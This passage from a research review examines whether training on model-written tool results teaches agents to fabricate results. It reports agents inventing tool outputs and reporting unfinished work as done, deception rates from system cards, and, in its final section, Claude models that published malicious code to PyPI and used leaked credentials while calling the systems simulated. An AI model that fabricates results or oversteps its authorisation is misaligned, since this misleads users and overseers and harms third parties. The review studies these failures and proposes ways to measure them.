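There is also some evidence that accurate prediction helps with later training. Che and colleagues cite *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), which found that models that represented the state of a Rubik's cube more accurately gained more from later RL. A cube follows a few fixed rules and its full state is visible, so prediction is both easier and more useful than it is for an airline's records.

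### Which tokens are worth predicting

Much of a tool result is impossible to predict. Nobody could work out the passenger's name from the code K7QX2M, and a model trained to predict it will at best memorise it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds result prediction to RL but gives less weight to the unpredictable tokens. A model trained this way should learn that a successful update returns a confirmation and a fare difference, while the exact amount has little effect on its training.

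Zhang and colleagues tried another selective approach, removing the easy-to-predict parts of the output (echoed commands, repeated lines and standard headings) and having the model predict only the rest. After SFT, the model succeeded on 7.2% of single attempts, no better than the 7.9% it achieved when it had predicted the complete output.

Giving less weight to unpredictable tokens would reduce how much a model learns from the made-up names and prices in offline-written traces, since these vary from trace to trace. But it would not stop the model from learning a false rule that the traces follow consistently. If the writer model always confirms forbidden changes, the confirmation is easy to predict, so the trained model would learn it with nearly full weight.

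A model trained to predict results approximates P, the tool's real behaviour, if the traces were executed, but offline-written traces teach it Q, the writer model's guess, which is often wrong about state changes. Neither ActObs nor the audit tested SFT with λ above 0 on results written by a language model, so λ = 0 is still the safer choice for these traces.

### An agent that writes its own tool results

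*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than unmasking. It trains an agent by RL without any tool or separate simulator. The agent writes a call, switches roles to write the tool's reply, then reads that reply and decides what to do next. One model therefore supplies both p(a | h) and Q(o | h, a), and training changes both.

No true result exists for comparison, so the λ formula doesn't apply. Each attempt gets a reward R for how well the task went, and everything the model wrote in that attempt, tool replies included, gets the credit

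R − μ

where μ is the average reward for the same role across four attempts at the task. A made-up reply thus earns credit when the attempt ends well, whether or not a real tool would have given it. In principle, the model could raise its reward by inventing a free seat on a full flight. The printed instructions for the tool's role limit this only a little. They require an error if the tool isn't on the list or the arguments don't fit its documentation, and otherwise ask for a reasonable result, consistent with any earlier examples.

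On tests where working programs returned the tool results, the method still helped the largest model. Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-Bench was 30.0% before training, 31.2% after ordinary RL and 36.7% with EnvACE. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it rose from 42.1% to 45.3%. Qwen3-4B barely improved on τ²-Bench (27.9% to 28.5%) and fell from 37.3% to 29.6% on the multi-turn tasks.

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement over ordinary RL to the agent having learned how tools respond, but a variant of their method suggests that this explains only part of it. In the variant, one model chose the actions and a separate one wrote the tool results. The acting model never practised writing tool results, yet the variant averaged 35.5% on τ²-Bench and achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain over ordinary RL. Using one model for both roles added only 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues also don't specify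 what answered the calls in the ordinary RL run, so some of the gain may come from a different source of replies.

The ability to imagine a tool's reply may be more useful after training, when the agent can try out a plan before using the real tools. The trained 8B model rehearsed each task twice with imagined replies, criticised its attempts, wrote itself a recommendation and then acted once with the real tools. Its τ²-Bench average rose from 31.4% to 38.0%. These runs used more random sampling, which is probably why the starting figure is lower than 36.7%. When the original Qwen3-8B wrote the imagined replies instead, the average reached only 32.2%, so the extra thinking time can't account for most of the gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

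Xu and colleagues call such a reply "a model prediction and not a verified fact about the world". They recommend real execution and checking wherever mistakes have consequences.

One EnvACE example resembles the flight change used here. A customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a different flight, which the rules don't allow. Two other models called the update tool and failed. The EnvACE agent first imagined the call and predicted that it would fail because some required information was missing. That was not quite the fare rule, but the prediction led the agent to look up the reservation before acting. A model trained on invented confirmations might have predicted success and gone ahead with the change.

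## Whether invented results teach models to fabricate results

An agent that practised writing tool results in training may keep writing them after deployment, when a real tool should supply them. For example, an agent might write a call to move a customer's flight to 4 June, but the call never reaches the airline. The agent still tells her that she now flies on 4 June and that the change cost $35. This result is fabricated, because no tool returned it. Deployed models do this, some of them often. It's much less clear that they learned it from traces written without running the tools, since several other things could cause it.

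### Fabrication and three failures that resemble it

The agent could also mislead the customer after a tool has really run. If it looks up flight 481 instead of 418, the result is genuine but is for the wrong flight. If the tool returns a fare difference of $35 and the agent reports $53, the agent has misread a genuine result. And if the agent promises to phone the airline when it can't make calls, it makes a false claim about its abilities, whether or not any tool ran.

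Researchers often call all of these hallucination, and one answer can combine them. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. The model had no laptop, so any output it reported from that run was also a fabricated result. That model is now old, and few users would have believed the claim.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a less conspicuous case, in which an agent needs a file but its download tool doesn't work. The agent makes up the file's contents, saves them under the expected name and reports success. A user who checks will find a file, and any program that reads it later will use the invented contents as if they were real.

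### Measuring fabrication in thirteen agents

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Earlier versions of the paper used language-model judges, but the revised version uses a validator, an ordinary program that works out what the tools should have returned.

This is possible because most of the simulated tools give the same reply to the same call. The validator repeated 10,396 recorded calls and got the recorded result every time, except for dates that depend on when a forecast runs. It then checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, whether the stored data ended up as the request required, and whether the correct results support the values in the answer. It derives the correct calls from the user's request because the benchmark's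 answer key contradicted the request in 360 of the 945 tasks that could be checked.

Gurram applied a separate rule to 2,150 of the traces, flagging a trace as fabricated if no tool had returned anything and the final answer still asserted a result or a completed action. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

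These figures are probably too low. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the traces that contained no tool call, it agreed with 96% of the rule's flags but found that the rule had missed about a third of the fabrications. By the judge's count, Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated results in 65.5% of its traces and Hermes in 48.5%. Gurram treats the judge's figures as provisional until people have labelled the same traces.

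### Calls that never ran

The proprietary models produced 469 traces in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. Gurram's software didn't pause the model to run the tool after a call, and it ended the task once it found a final answer, so the call never ran. An agent could therefore request the weather in Mumbai and state a temperature in the next line.

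A different interface changed the behaviour a good deal. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its traces with this software and in 93.5% with a built-in format for tool calls. Gurram recommends using such a format, stopping after each call, or rejecting any answer that follows a call that hasn't run.

But the software doesn't explain everything, because the models behaved differently from one another when no call had run. By the judge's count, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of 30 such traces and DeepSeek-V3 in 24 of 28, but GPT-4o-mini in only 29 of 120. An agent that doesn't fabricate may leave a placeholder, say what it intends to do or decline to answer. The software determines whether a premature answer reaches the user, but the model writes it, and training may well affect how often the model does so. Gurram didn't examine how any of the 13 agents had been trained.

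### Judges that accept fabricated answers

The benchmark's reference texts describe the tasks without giving the answers. One reads "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a judge that compares an answer with it can't tell whether the temperature is right or whether any tool ran. Gurram compared three ways of scoring the same traces: a word-matching rule, a majority vote of three language models, and the validator. The table shows the percentage each method accepted and the percentage the validator classed as fabricated.

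| Model | Word matching | Model judges | Validator | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 48.6 | 77.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 69.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2 | 43.1 | 66.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8 | 20.6 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3 | 30.4 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6 | 28.1 | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 51.0 |

The o3-mini figures come from only 35 traces, compared with 306 for each of the other models. The last row shows that the model judges rated Gemini-2.0-Flash above GPT-4.1-nano, even though Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of its traces and GPT-4.1-nano never fabricated a result. A developer who used those judges to choose demonstrations would have kept many fabricated answers and discarded many honest ones.

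The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. Gurram measured how well 17 combinations of judge and prompt agreed with three human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

Human labels weren't a reliable standard either, because the annotators saw the same uninformative reference texts. The annotators disagreed with the validator on 18 of 85 traces. When Gurram checked those 18 against the recomputed tool results, the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, no tool had run and the annotators had accepted a plausible description of a result.

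Simple automatic monitoring did little better. One rule withheld an answer if it contained a number that appeared in no tool result. Of the GPT-4o-mini answers it withheld, only 24% were wrong by the labels available for that test, although more than half of the model's answers were wrong overall. The rule had flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. It also has nothing to compare an answer with when no tool has run, which is when these agents fabricated results. Checking the log of executed calls would settle most such cases, but the judges never saw the log.

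### Genuine results from the wrong call

An agent can also give a false answer because it relies on what a tool returns. Gurram tested this by changing one argument of an agent's first call after the agent had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester. The altered call was still valid, so the tool returned a real result for the wrong city. Gurram paired each of these runs with one in which the same model did the same task without interference.

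Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was larger, from 26.3% to 71.0%, in the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed because of a bad format.

The interference turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and only 27 ended in a fabricated result. Most of the new errors therefore came from agents that passed on, or built on, a real result from a call with the wrong argument. The three model judges detected an increase of only 2.5 points on the same pairs, largely because they marked most answers wrong in both conditions.

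Fabrication can make a model look robust in this kind of test. Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4% because it ran so few calls that there was almost nothing to corrupt.

### Simulated and real tools at test time

Gurram also ran a small pilot to see whether agents fabricate more when the tools are simulated. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter. The pilot counted a trace as fabricated if no tool call succeeded but the model still answered confidently. With simulated tools, 44 of 320 traces (13.8%) were fabricated, compared with 37 of 320 (11.6%) with real ones.

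The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points fewer fabrications with real tools to 1.2 points more. GPT-4.1 showed a larger gap, with 8.8 points fewer fabrications with real tools, but random variation between runs probably accounts for much of the overall difference. In 23 of the 33 cases where a model fabricated under only one condition, the model tried to call a tool in one run but not the other, so the runs had diverged before either kind of tool could return a result.

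The pilot changed the tools that already trained models used, not the traces they had trained on. It provides some evidence that testing agents on simulated tools gives a fair estimate of how much they fabricate, but it doesn't show what training on simulated results does.

### What developers report about newer models

Gurram's agents are now old, and developers have published checks on newer models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5.2, measures what it calls deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The table gives the rates in percent.

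| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real user traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Every browsing call returns an error | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1 | 54.0 |

The figure for real traffic covers lying about which tools ran or what they returned, along with invented citations, overconfidence and claims of background work. The monitors therefore caught GPT-5.2 misreporting a tool at most this often. They read the model's reasoning and may have missed other cases.

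GPT-5.2 improved greatly on ordinary traffic but hardly at all when its browsing tool was broken. An average over everyday use can hide this because tools usually work. The coding figure is harder to interpret because in some of those tasks the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

By March 2026, OpenAI was also tracking a behaviour that its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", seen earlier in GPT-5.1. If the label is accurate, a tool does run in these cases, so checking only whether some call was executed would miss them.

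The September 2026 results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are much better. One test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search when the search tool is unavailable, and counts the final messages in which the model doesn't admit this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of completed work or checks, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. The tests left out a standing instruction against such behaviour that OpenAI includes in its own products. These ratios don't show how often either model misreports tool use in practice, but they show that the behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next.

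Anthropic's models seem to have changed in a similar way. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier Claude models often wrote both a tool call and its result "as if a shell or database had executed". Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The earlier models' output has the same form as a trace written in one pass. This is the most suggestive evidence that offline-written training data is to blame, but it doesn't show where the behavior came from.

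Newer Claude models still sometimes misreport their work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of a later Anthropic system card, describes failures in 886 real work sessions inside the company, in which Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. An unofficial page, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, collects user complaints about Claude Opus 4.8. The most specific complaint is that the model invents tool output when the software cancels part of a batch of simultaneous calls. Bug reports can't show how often this happens, but this one identifies a trigger that developers could test.

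### Four explanations

The case against invented training results is strongest when they are unmasked (λ = 1), because the model may then learn to write a tool's reply instead of calling the tool, as Verma warns. But a model trained on unmasked genuine results is also trained to write tool replies. If that training causes the habit, masking the results should prevent it, but running the tools to get genuine results should not.

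A model could also learn to fabricate results before any tool-use training. Many web pages contain terminal sessions that show a command followed by its output, and pre-training teaches the model to predict both. Masking the outputs during later training avoids reinforcing the habit but doesn't undo it.

A loss mask on tool results doesn't cover the agent's own messages. If the writer model invents a confirmation that lists no fare difference, then has the agent tell the customer that the change cost $35, the model being trained learns from a figure that no result supports. Traces in which every call succeeds, whether invented or executed, also give the agent no practice in saying that a tool didn't answer.

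Gurram's 462 traces are the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, and they suggest that the cause is the software running the model. If the program stops the model at the tool call, the model can't report a temperature before the weather tool has replied. That explanation works less well for OpenAI's broken browsing tool, where the calls returned an error and GPT-5.2 still misled the user about 9% of the time.

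Rewards may matter more there. If a judge in RL sees only the final answer, a confident guess gets a higher average reward than an admission that the tool failed, because some guesses are right and the judge may accept some wrong ones. Gurram's word-matching rule would have rewarded Gemini-2.0-Flash for 63.4% of its answers, when only 5.6% were properly obtained. Nobody trained a model on that rule, so this illustrates the incentive but doesn't measure its effect.

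Rewards in training could also explain the results of the missing-image test. Some prompts required a format, such as a single integer, that left no room to say the image was missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had prioritized following the format over declining to answer. But the strict format made no difference to GPT-5.1, which answered about 34% of the time with or without it. The prompt alone therefore can't explain GPT-5.2's behavior. Something must have changed between the two models, possibly training that rewarded strict obedience more heavily.

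Role-play best explains the content of some fabrications. Models learn to write from text by people, and people do run code on laptops. o3 told one user that it had spent a weekend reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Such a claim fools nobody and has no obvious benefit for the model, so it looks more like an imitation of a human colleague than a strategy for pleasing a judge. A claim to have run code on a laptop is harder to classify, because an answer might well get a higher mark if the model says it tested it. Some researchers read o3's behaviour mainly as imitation and others mainly as a product of rewards, and the same fabricated claim can usually support both readings.

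These causes can also work together. Pre-training may teach a model to write output after a command, rewards may favour a confident answer over an admission, and poor software may fail to catch the answer. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra doesn't help separate these causes, since OpenAI says it made changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in RL.

### Fixes that work for one set of tools

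Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a model not to fabricate needs to know whether the improvement will last when the tools change. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence about wrong calls. It defines a hallucination as a call to a wrong or non-existent tool, or a call with invalid arguments, which excludes invented results.

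The researchers tested five published methods for reducing such errors on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each method had been tuned on tools with their original names and descriptions. They then replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, reworded its description, renamed its arguments, or added similar tools that did something else, but always left a correct tool available.

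Without any of the five methods, Llama chose a wrong tool 22.7% of the time with the original names and 50.4% after the replacement. Gorilla-style training lowered the error rate to 13.2% with the original names but raised it to 58.9% after the replacement. The model had apparently learned to prefer familiar names instead of using the tool list. When Qi and colleagues removed the list and asked six models for a call ten times, the models produced their most frequent tool name 61% to 78% of the time on average. All five methods strengthened these preferences.

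Qi and colleagues call this hallucination escape, because errors removed in one setting reappear in others. The name slightly overstates the effect. With the original tools, the methods lowered errors by 8.0 points on average. The paper reports a 13.5-point increase elsewhere, but that is the total over five altered settings, an average of 2.7 points each. Averaged over all six settings, the error rate was 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than before, so the methods brought no overall benefit but did little overall harm.

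Training on varied tools helps, though mostly with the kinds of variation in the training data. A sixth method, RoTTuning, trains on altered tools. It lowered Llama's average error rate from 41.4% to 35.8%, but made errors more common when only the description changed or when similar tools were added. The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, detects when a habitual choice conflicts with the current tool list and increases the model's attention to the list, without changing the model's weights. It lowered the average error rate to 17.2%.

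The same thing could happen with fabricated results. A model might learn to admit that a search tool is unavailable but still invent the output of a database tool it has never seen. Or it might report an error message but make up a result when the reply is empty. Qi and colleagues didn't test this, and single calls differ a good deal from final answers. Still, the possibility is a reason not to assume that a model with a good score on one broken tool will handle other failures as well.

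### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies trained models on matched traces that differ only in whether a tool returned the results. Such traces are hard to make because an agent's later steps depend on what it has read. One solution is to start from executed traces and change the facts consistently. In the altered copy of the flight example, the fare difference would become $41 in both the tool result and the closing message. The result would be invented, but the agent's behaviour would be the same and every figure would still be grounded in a tool result. For a third set, a writer model would invent replies to the same calls without seeing the real ones, and the researchers would keep only traces in which the agent's next steps still made sense. That set would contain the mistakes writer models make about tool behaviour.

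Researchers could train copies of one model on each set and vary the other suspected causes separately.

| Suspected cause | What to vary | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Real or invented results, with the mask on | More fabrication after training on invented results |
| Practice in writing results | λ = 0 or λ = 1 | More fabrication with λ = 1, even if the results are real |
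| Software | Whether the program stops the model after a call | Much less fabrication with the stop, whatever the training |
| Rewards | Whether the judge in RL sees the log of calls or only the answer | More fabrication if the judge sees only the answer |
| Role-play | Whether the agent's part reads like a human colleague or a program | More claims about laptops and weekends after the human version |

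The tests should cover working tools, missing tools and calls that the software cancels, and should use tool names that don't appear in the training data. A program should count the fabrications using the log of executed calls, because judges and annotators did badly without the log.

The experiment would also have to be large. If training on invented results raised the fabrication rate from 10% to 13%, the increase would matter to an airline with a million bookings to change. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,800 test tasks per model. They would also need several training runs of each kind to check that the difference didn't come from random variation between runs. Gurram's pilot had 80 tasks for each of its four models, and a test of that size would probably miss a three-point increase.

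## Conduct when real tools fail or cause real effects

A working airline system can time out, return an incomplete record or charge a card twice. An agent trained only on invented replies may never have seen such failures. It may also have had no reason to hesitate before a step it can't undo, because nothing in training affected a real passenger.

### Replies that are too cooperative

Suppose the agent sends the flight change, the airline moves the booking and charges $35, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout. If it sends the change again, the customer may pay twice. The agent should look up the booking first and retry only if the date is still 3 June.

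A writer model can put such an episode into a trace, but only if its prompt or examples lead it to. Several simulators described earlier tend to make such episodes less likely. Simia-RL's simulator explained why a call had failed when the real environment gave no explanation, DiGiT-TC's turned the correct call into a hint, and ToolAlpaca's prompt called for at least three items unless the request set a limit.

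When a trace is written in one pass, its booking confirmations are invented and there is no stored booking that could contradict them, so the agent never learns to check the stored booking. Cancelling an invented booking also harms no one. SFT treats the tokens of a cancellation like those of a look-up, although a wrong cancellation does far more harm than a wrong look-up.

Demonstrations made by running the tools don't necessarily show an agent how to act when tools fail or cause real effects. ToolLLM and TOUCAN filtered out many of the failures, and calls to a stand-in tool don't affect real people.

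### Four places where practice and use differ

Robotics researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the performance a robot loses when it moves from a simulator to the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents that use tools. They define the gap as

G = ψₛ − ψᵣ

where ψₛ is the agent's score in the simulated setting and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real one. They divide the causes into four parts.

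| Part | What can differ in real use | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent sees | Typing errors, other languages, irrelevant text | The customer writes the city's name in Chinese |
| Action: what it can do | Tools that overlap or share a name | Two servers each offer an update tool |
| Transition: how the world changes | Timeouts, partial failures, request limits | The update times out |
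| Reward: what counts as success | Delays and fees, as well as a correct result | The agent pays for a service that it could have had free |

Invented results most directly affect the transition part, the difference between Q, the language model's guess, and P, the tool's real behaviour. They can also hide an observation problem. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. A simulator that reads both languages could easily accept such a call, and the agent would learn that such calls work.

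Liu and colleagues recommend two remedies from robotics. The first, domain randomisation, varies training conditions widely, such as how often calls time out, so that real conditions are less likely to be new to the agent. The second is to learn a correction that makes a simulator's clean replies more realistic, which would require some real replies. Their paper is a research agenda, and they test neither remedy.

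### Twenty-two disturbances

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four parts to test 21 models. Most are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one is OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now old. The test disturbs 199 single-request tasks in 22 ways, each based on a bug report or a published study.

| Part | One of the disturbances | Typical loss of accuracy |
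|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name and the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The first call returns a timeout | About 30 points |
| Reward | A more expensive tool has "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |

The largest losses came when the user asked for the cheapest or quickest option. Models tended to pick the tool whose name sounded cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. Qi and colleagues' models also relied on familiar names.

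Larger models didn't reliably handle failed tool calls better. In LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% on undisturbed tasks and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.9%. After a failed first call, the smaller model scored about 42% and the larger one about 38%.

To test the transition part, the researchers' software intercepts the model's first call and returns one of six fixed error messages. The model then gets one more turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call. All six messages make the failure obvious, so the test doesn't cover false confirmations or missing data. It also rewards retrying more than judging whether to retry. One of the errors is for invalid or expired credentials, and a real service would probably reject the same call again. After a timeout on a payment, an immediate retry could charge the customer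 twice.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, by RL on examples with disturbed requests, tool lists and descriptions. They left out runtime errors to test whether the training would also help with those. The last column below is the model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks minus its reported drop in accuracy.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Undisturbed tasks | After a failed first call |
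|---|---|---|
| No tool-use training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| SFT on ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| RL on ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| RL on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The SFT result should worry anyone who trains agents on demonstrations without errors. After SFT, the model did almost as well as before when nothing went wrong, but it hardly ever recovered when something did. The lack of errors in the examples can't fully explain this, because RL on ordinary examples did much less damage. The result comes from a single small model, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

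Zhou and colleagues report that RL on ordinary examples widened the gap on runtime errors from 23.7 points to 31.5. Training on disturbed examples brought it to 23.1, about 27% smaller than with ordinary RL, but most of that improvement only reversed the increase from ordinary RL.

The researchers attribute the improvement to greater persistence. Across 1,194 tests with a failed first call, the model gave up without another call about 240 times, compared with 380 after ordinary RL. But it made a wrong second call about 462 times, compared with 428 after ordinary RL. A wrong call can be worse than giving up if it changes a booking, though a wrong look-up usually does no harm.

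Developers can apply the same disturbances to demonstrations written without running tools, because the disturbances only alter text. They can also invent error messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) summarizes a method called PALADIN, which added execution errors to ToolBench traces and trained agents to recover from them. It reports a recovery rate of 89.86% for these agents, compared with 23.75% for agents without this training. Invented results are therefore unrealistically free of problems mainly when developers don't request errors or other disturbances.

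### Failures without an error message

Kraishan tested what agents do when a tool returns a believable but wrong value. Six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, worked through 24 tasks from BFCL's multi-turn set. Kraishan's software caused one fault per run, and later calls worked normally unless the fault had removed the tool.

A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that figure is the fair baseline for the recovery rate.

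| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Run recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Notice that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Error for a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Believable wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed nearly all the announced faults but missed about four in ten wrong values. Some of those misses were unavoidable because Kraishan's software changed numbers by 20% to 60%, and an agent may have no way to tell from the conversation that a fare difference of $35 has become $50. Other wrong values were easier to catch, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold.

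The recovery figures make wrong values look harmless because they cover only the stored data. If an agent reads a wrong price and repeats it to the customer, the database doesn't change, so the figures miss the error. Gurram's agents made a similar error when they passed on genuine results for the wrong city.

Telling two Claude models to check every result didn't improve their detection of wrong values, which stayed at about 60%. Models with extended reasoning detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. They changed their next action more often but recovered no better.

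Kraishan did not examine how the models were trained, so the results don't show that invented data caused the misses. But traces written offline are poorly suited to teaching an agent to catch wrong values, because the model writing them normally makes each tool result fit the rest of the trace. A developer who wants demonstrations of this skill has to plan the error and write the correction.

### Trying tools out first

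Another way to prepare an agent for unreliable or unfamiliar tools is to teach it to experiment. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ToolMaster. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, is instructed to call the available tools with sample inputs to find out how they behave, then plan the task and correct itself when a call goes wrong. The researchers used the traces that followed these instructions and solved the request for SFT, then applied RL with a reward for the right format and a correct answer.

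The demonstrations came from 1,500 requests in ToolBench. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores on StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench designed to give stable results.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.4% |
| SFT on ordinary successful traces | 53.8% |
| SFT on traces with trials and corrections | 59.7% |
| SFT and RL without trials and corrections | 61.5% |
| SFT and RL with trials and corrections | 66.4% |

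Leaving the trials out of the SFT traces lowered the score by 4.3 points, and leaving out the corrections lowered it by 3.6. The full method also helped on ToolHop, a test with unfamiliar tools, where the same model rose from 16.7% to 37.4%. The largest improvement there was a drop in calls that failed to run. Qwen3-8B gained less, going from 38.6% to 45.0%.

An agent can learn about a tool by testing it only if the reply depends on how the tool works. If a writer model invents the reply, the trace can still teach the habit of experimenting, but the agent's conclusion applies only to the tool invented for that trace. A stand-in tool that runs as a program would at least respond consistently.

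The habit is also risky after deployment. Calling get_reservation_details with a sample reservation code does little harm, but calling update_reservation_flights with one may change a stranger's flight. Gao and colleagues warn that their model's tendency to explore could be unsafe when tools modify data, and they recommend guardrails or an isolated environment. A developer could also restrict trials to tools that only read data.

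### Practising caution where nobody gets hurt

Some lessons are too dangerous to teach with real tools. An agent learning to ask about the dose can't practise on real patients' prescriptions, but in a simulator it can repeatedly forget to ask without harming anyone. A simulator can also return a web page with a planted instruction to send the customer's card number to a stranger, so that the agent can practise ignoring it.

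ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, is an early example of safety testing with simulated tools. Plaut (2026) describes the procedure in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The agent receives one of 144 tasks and a set of tool specifications, and a language model simulates the result of each call. Another model then scores the finished trace from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness, using a list of risks the agent hasn't seen.

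Most of the requests are legitimate. In one, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files. In another, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount.

Plaut used the test to create training data. Running 27 models on every task produced 3,888 traces, which Plaut paired so that one trace in each pair scored at least two points higher than the other. Plaut then trained four open models on these pairs, keeping half of the tasks for testing. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better trace in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

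Before safety training, all 19 open models that Plaut examined typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The training changed that considerably, and 84% of the gain remained after a second round of training for helpfulness alone. Across all the training set-ups, however, the safer models were consistently less helpful (R² = 0.77). Even training for both goals together did not remove this trade-off, although the data contained examples that did well on both. In these, the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options, which usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness.

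The tools were simulated in both training and the final test. Plaut's results therefore show that caution learned from invented tool outputs carries over to new tasks with invented outputs. Plaut did not test whether it carries over to real tools.

*AgentBoundary* (September 2026) tries to avoid the loss of helpfulness by correcting two opposite mistakes. Each training record contains a thought from the agent, followed by simulated steps that show what should happen next. After an unsafe thought, the correction must block, check or redirect the harmful effect while keeping any safe work already done. After an unnecessary refusal, it must resume the authorised task, and general safety advice doesn't count as doing so.

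### Real systems taken for pretend ones

Practice with pretend tools may also teach a model that its actions have no consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

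In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that programmers use to download Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its environment as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, but by September it had concluded that the model was discounting evidence to justify its actions.

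Two experiments support that conclusion. In the first, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier conversation, and were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. In the second, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

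Only two of the four incidents fit the explanation that models mistake real systems for simulated ones. In one of them, an internal research model decided that it was working in a copy of the whole internet, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the incident with further evidence that the company was real, the model still engaged with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that its targets were part of the exercise and never called them simulated. For the two Opus models, practice in checking permission would probably help more than practice in recognising real systems.

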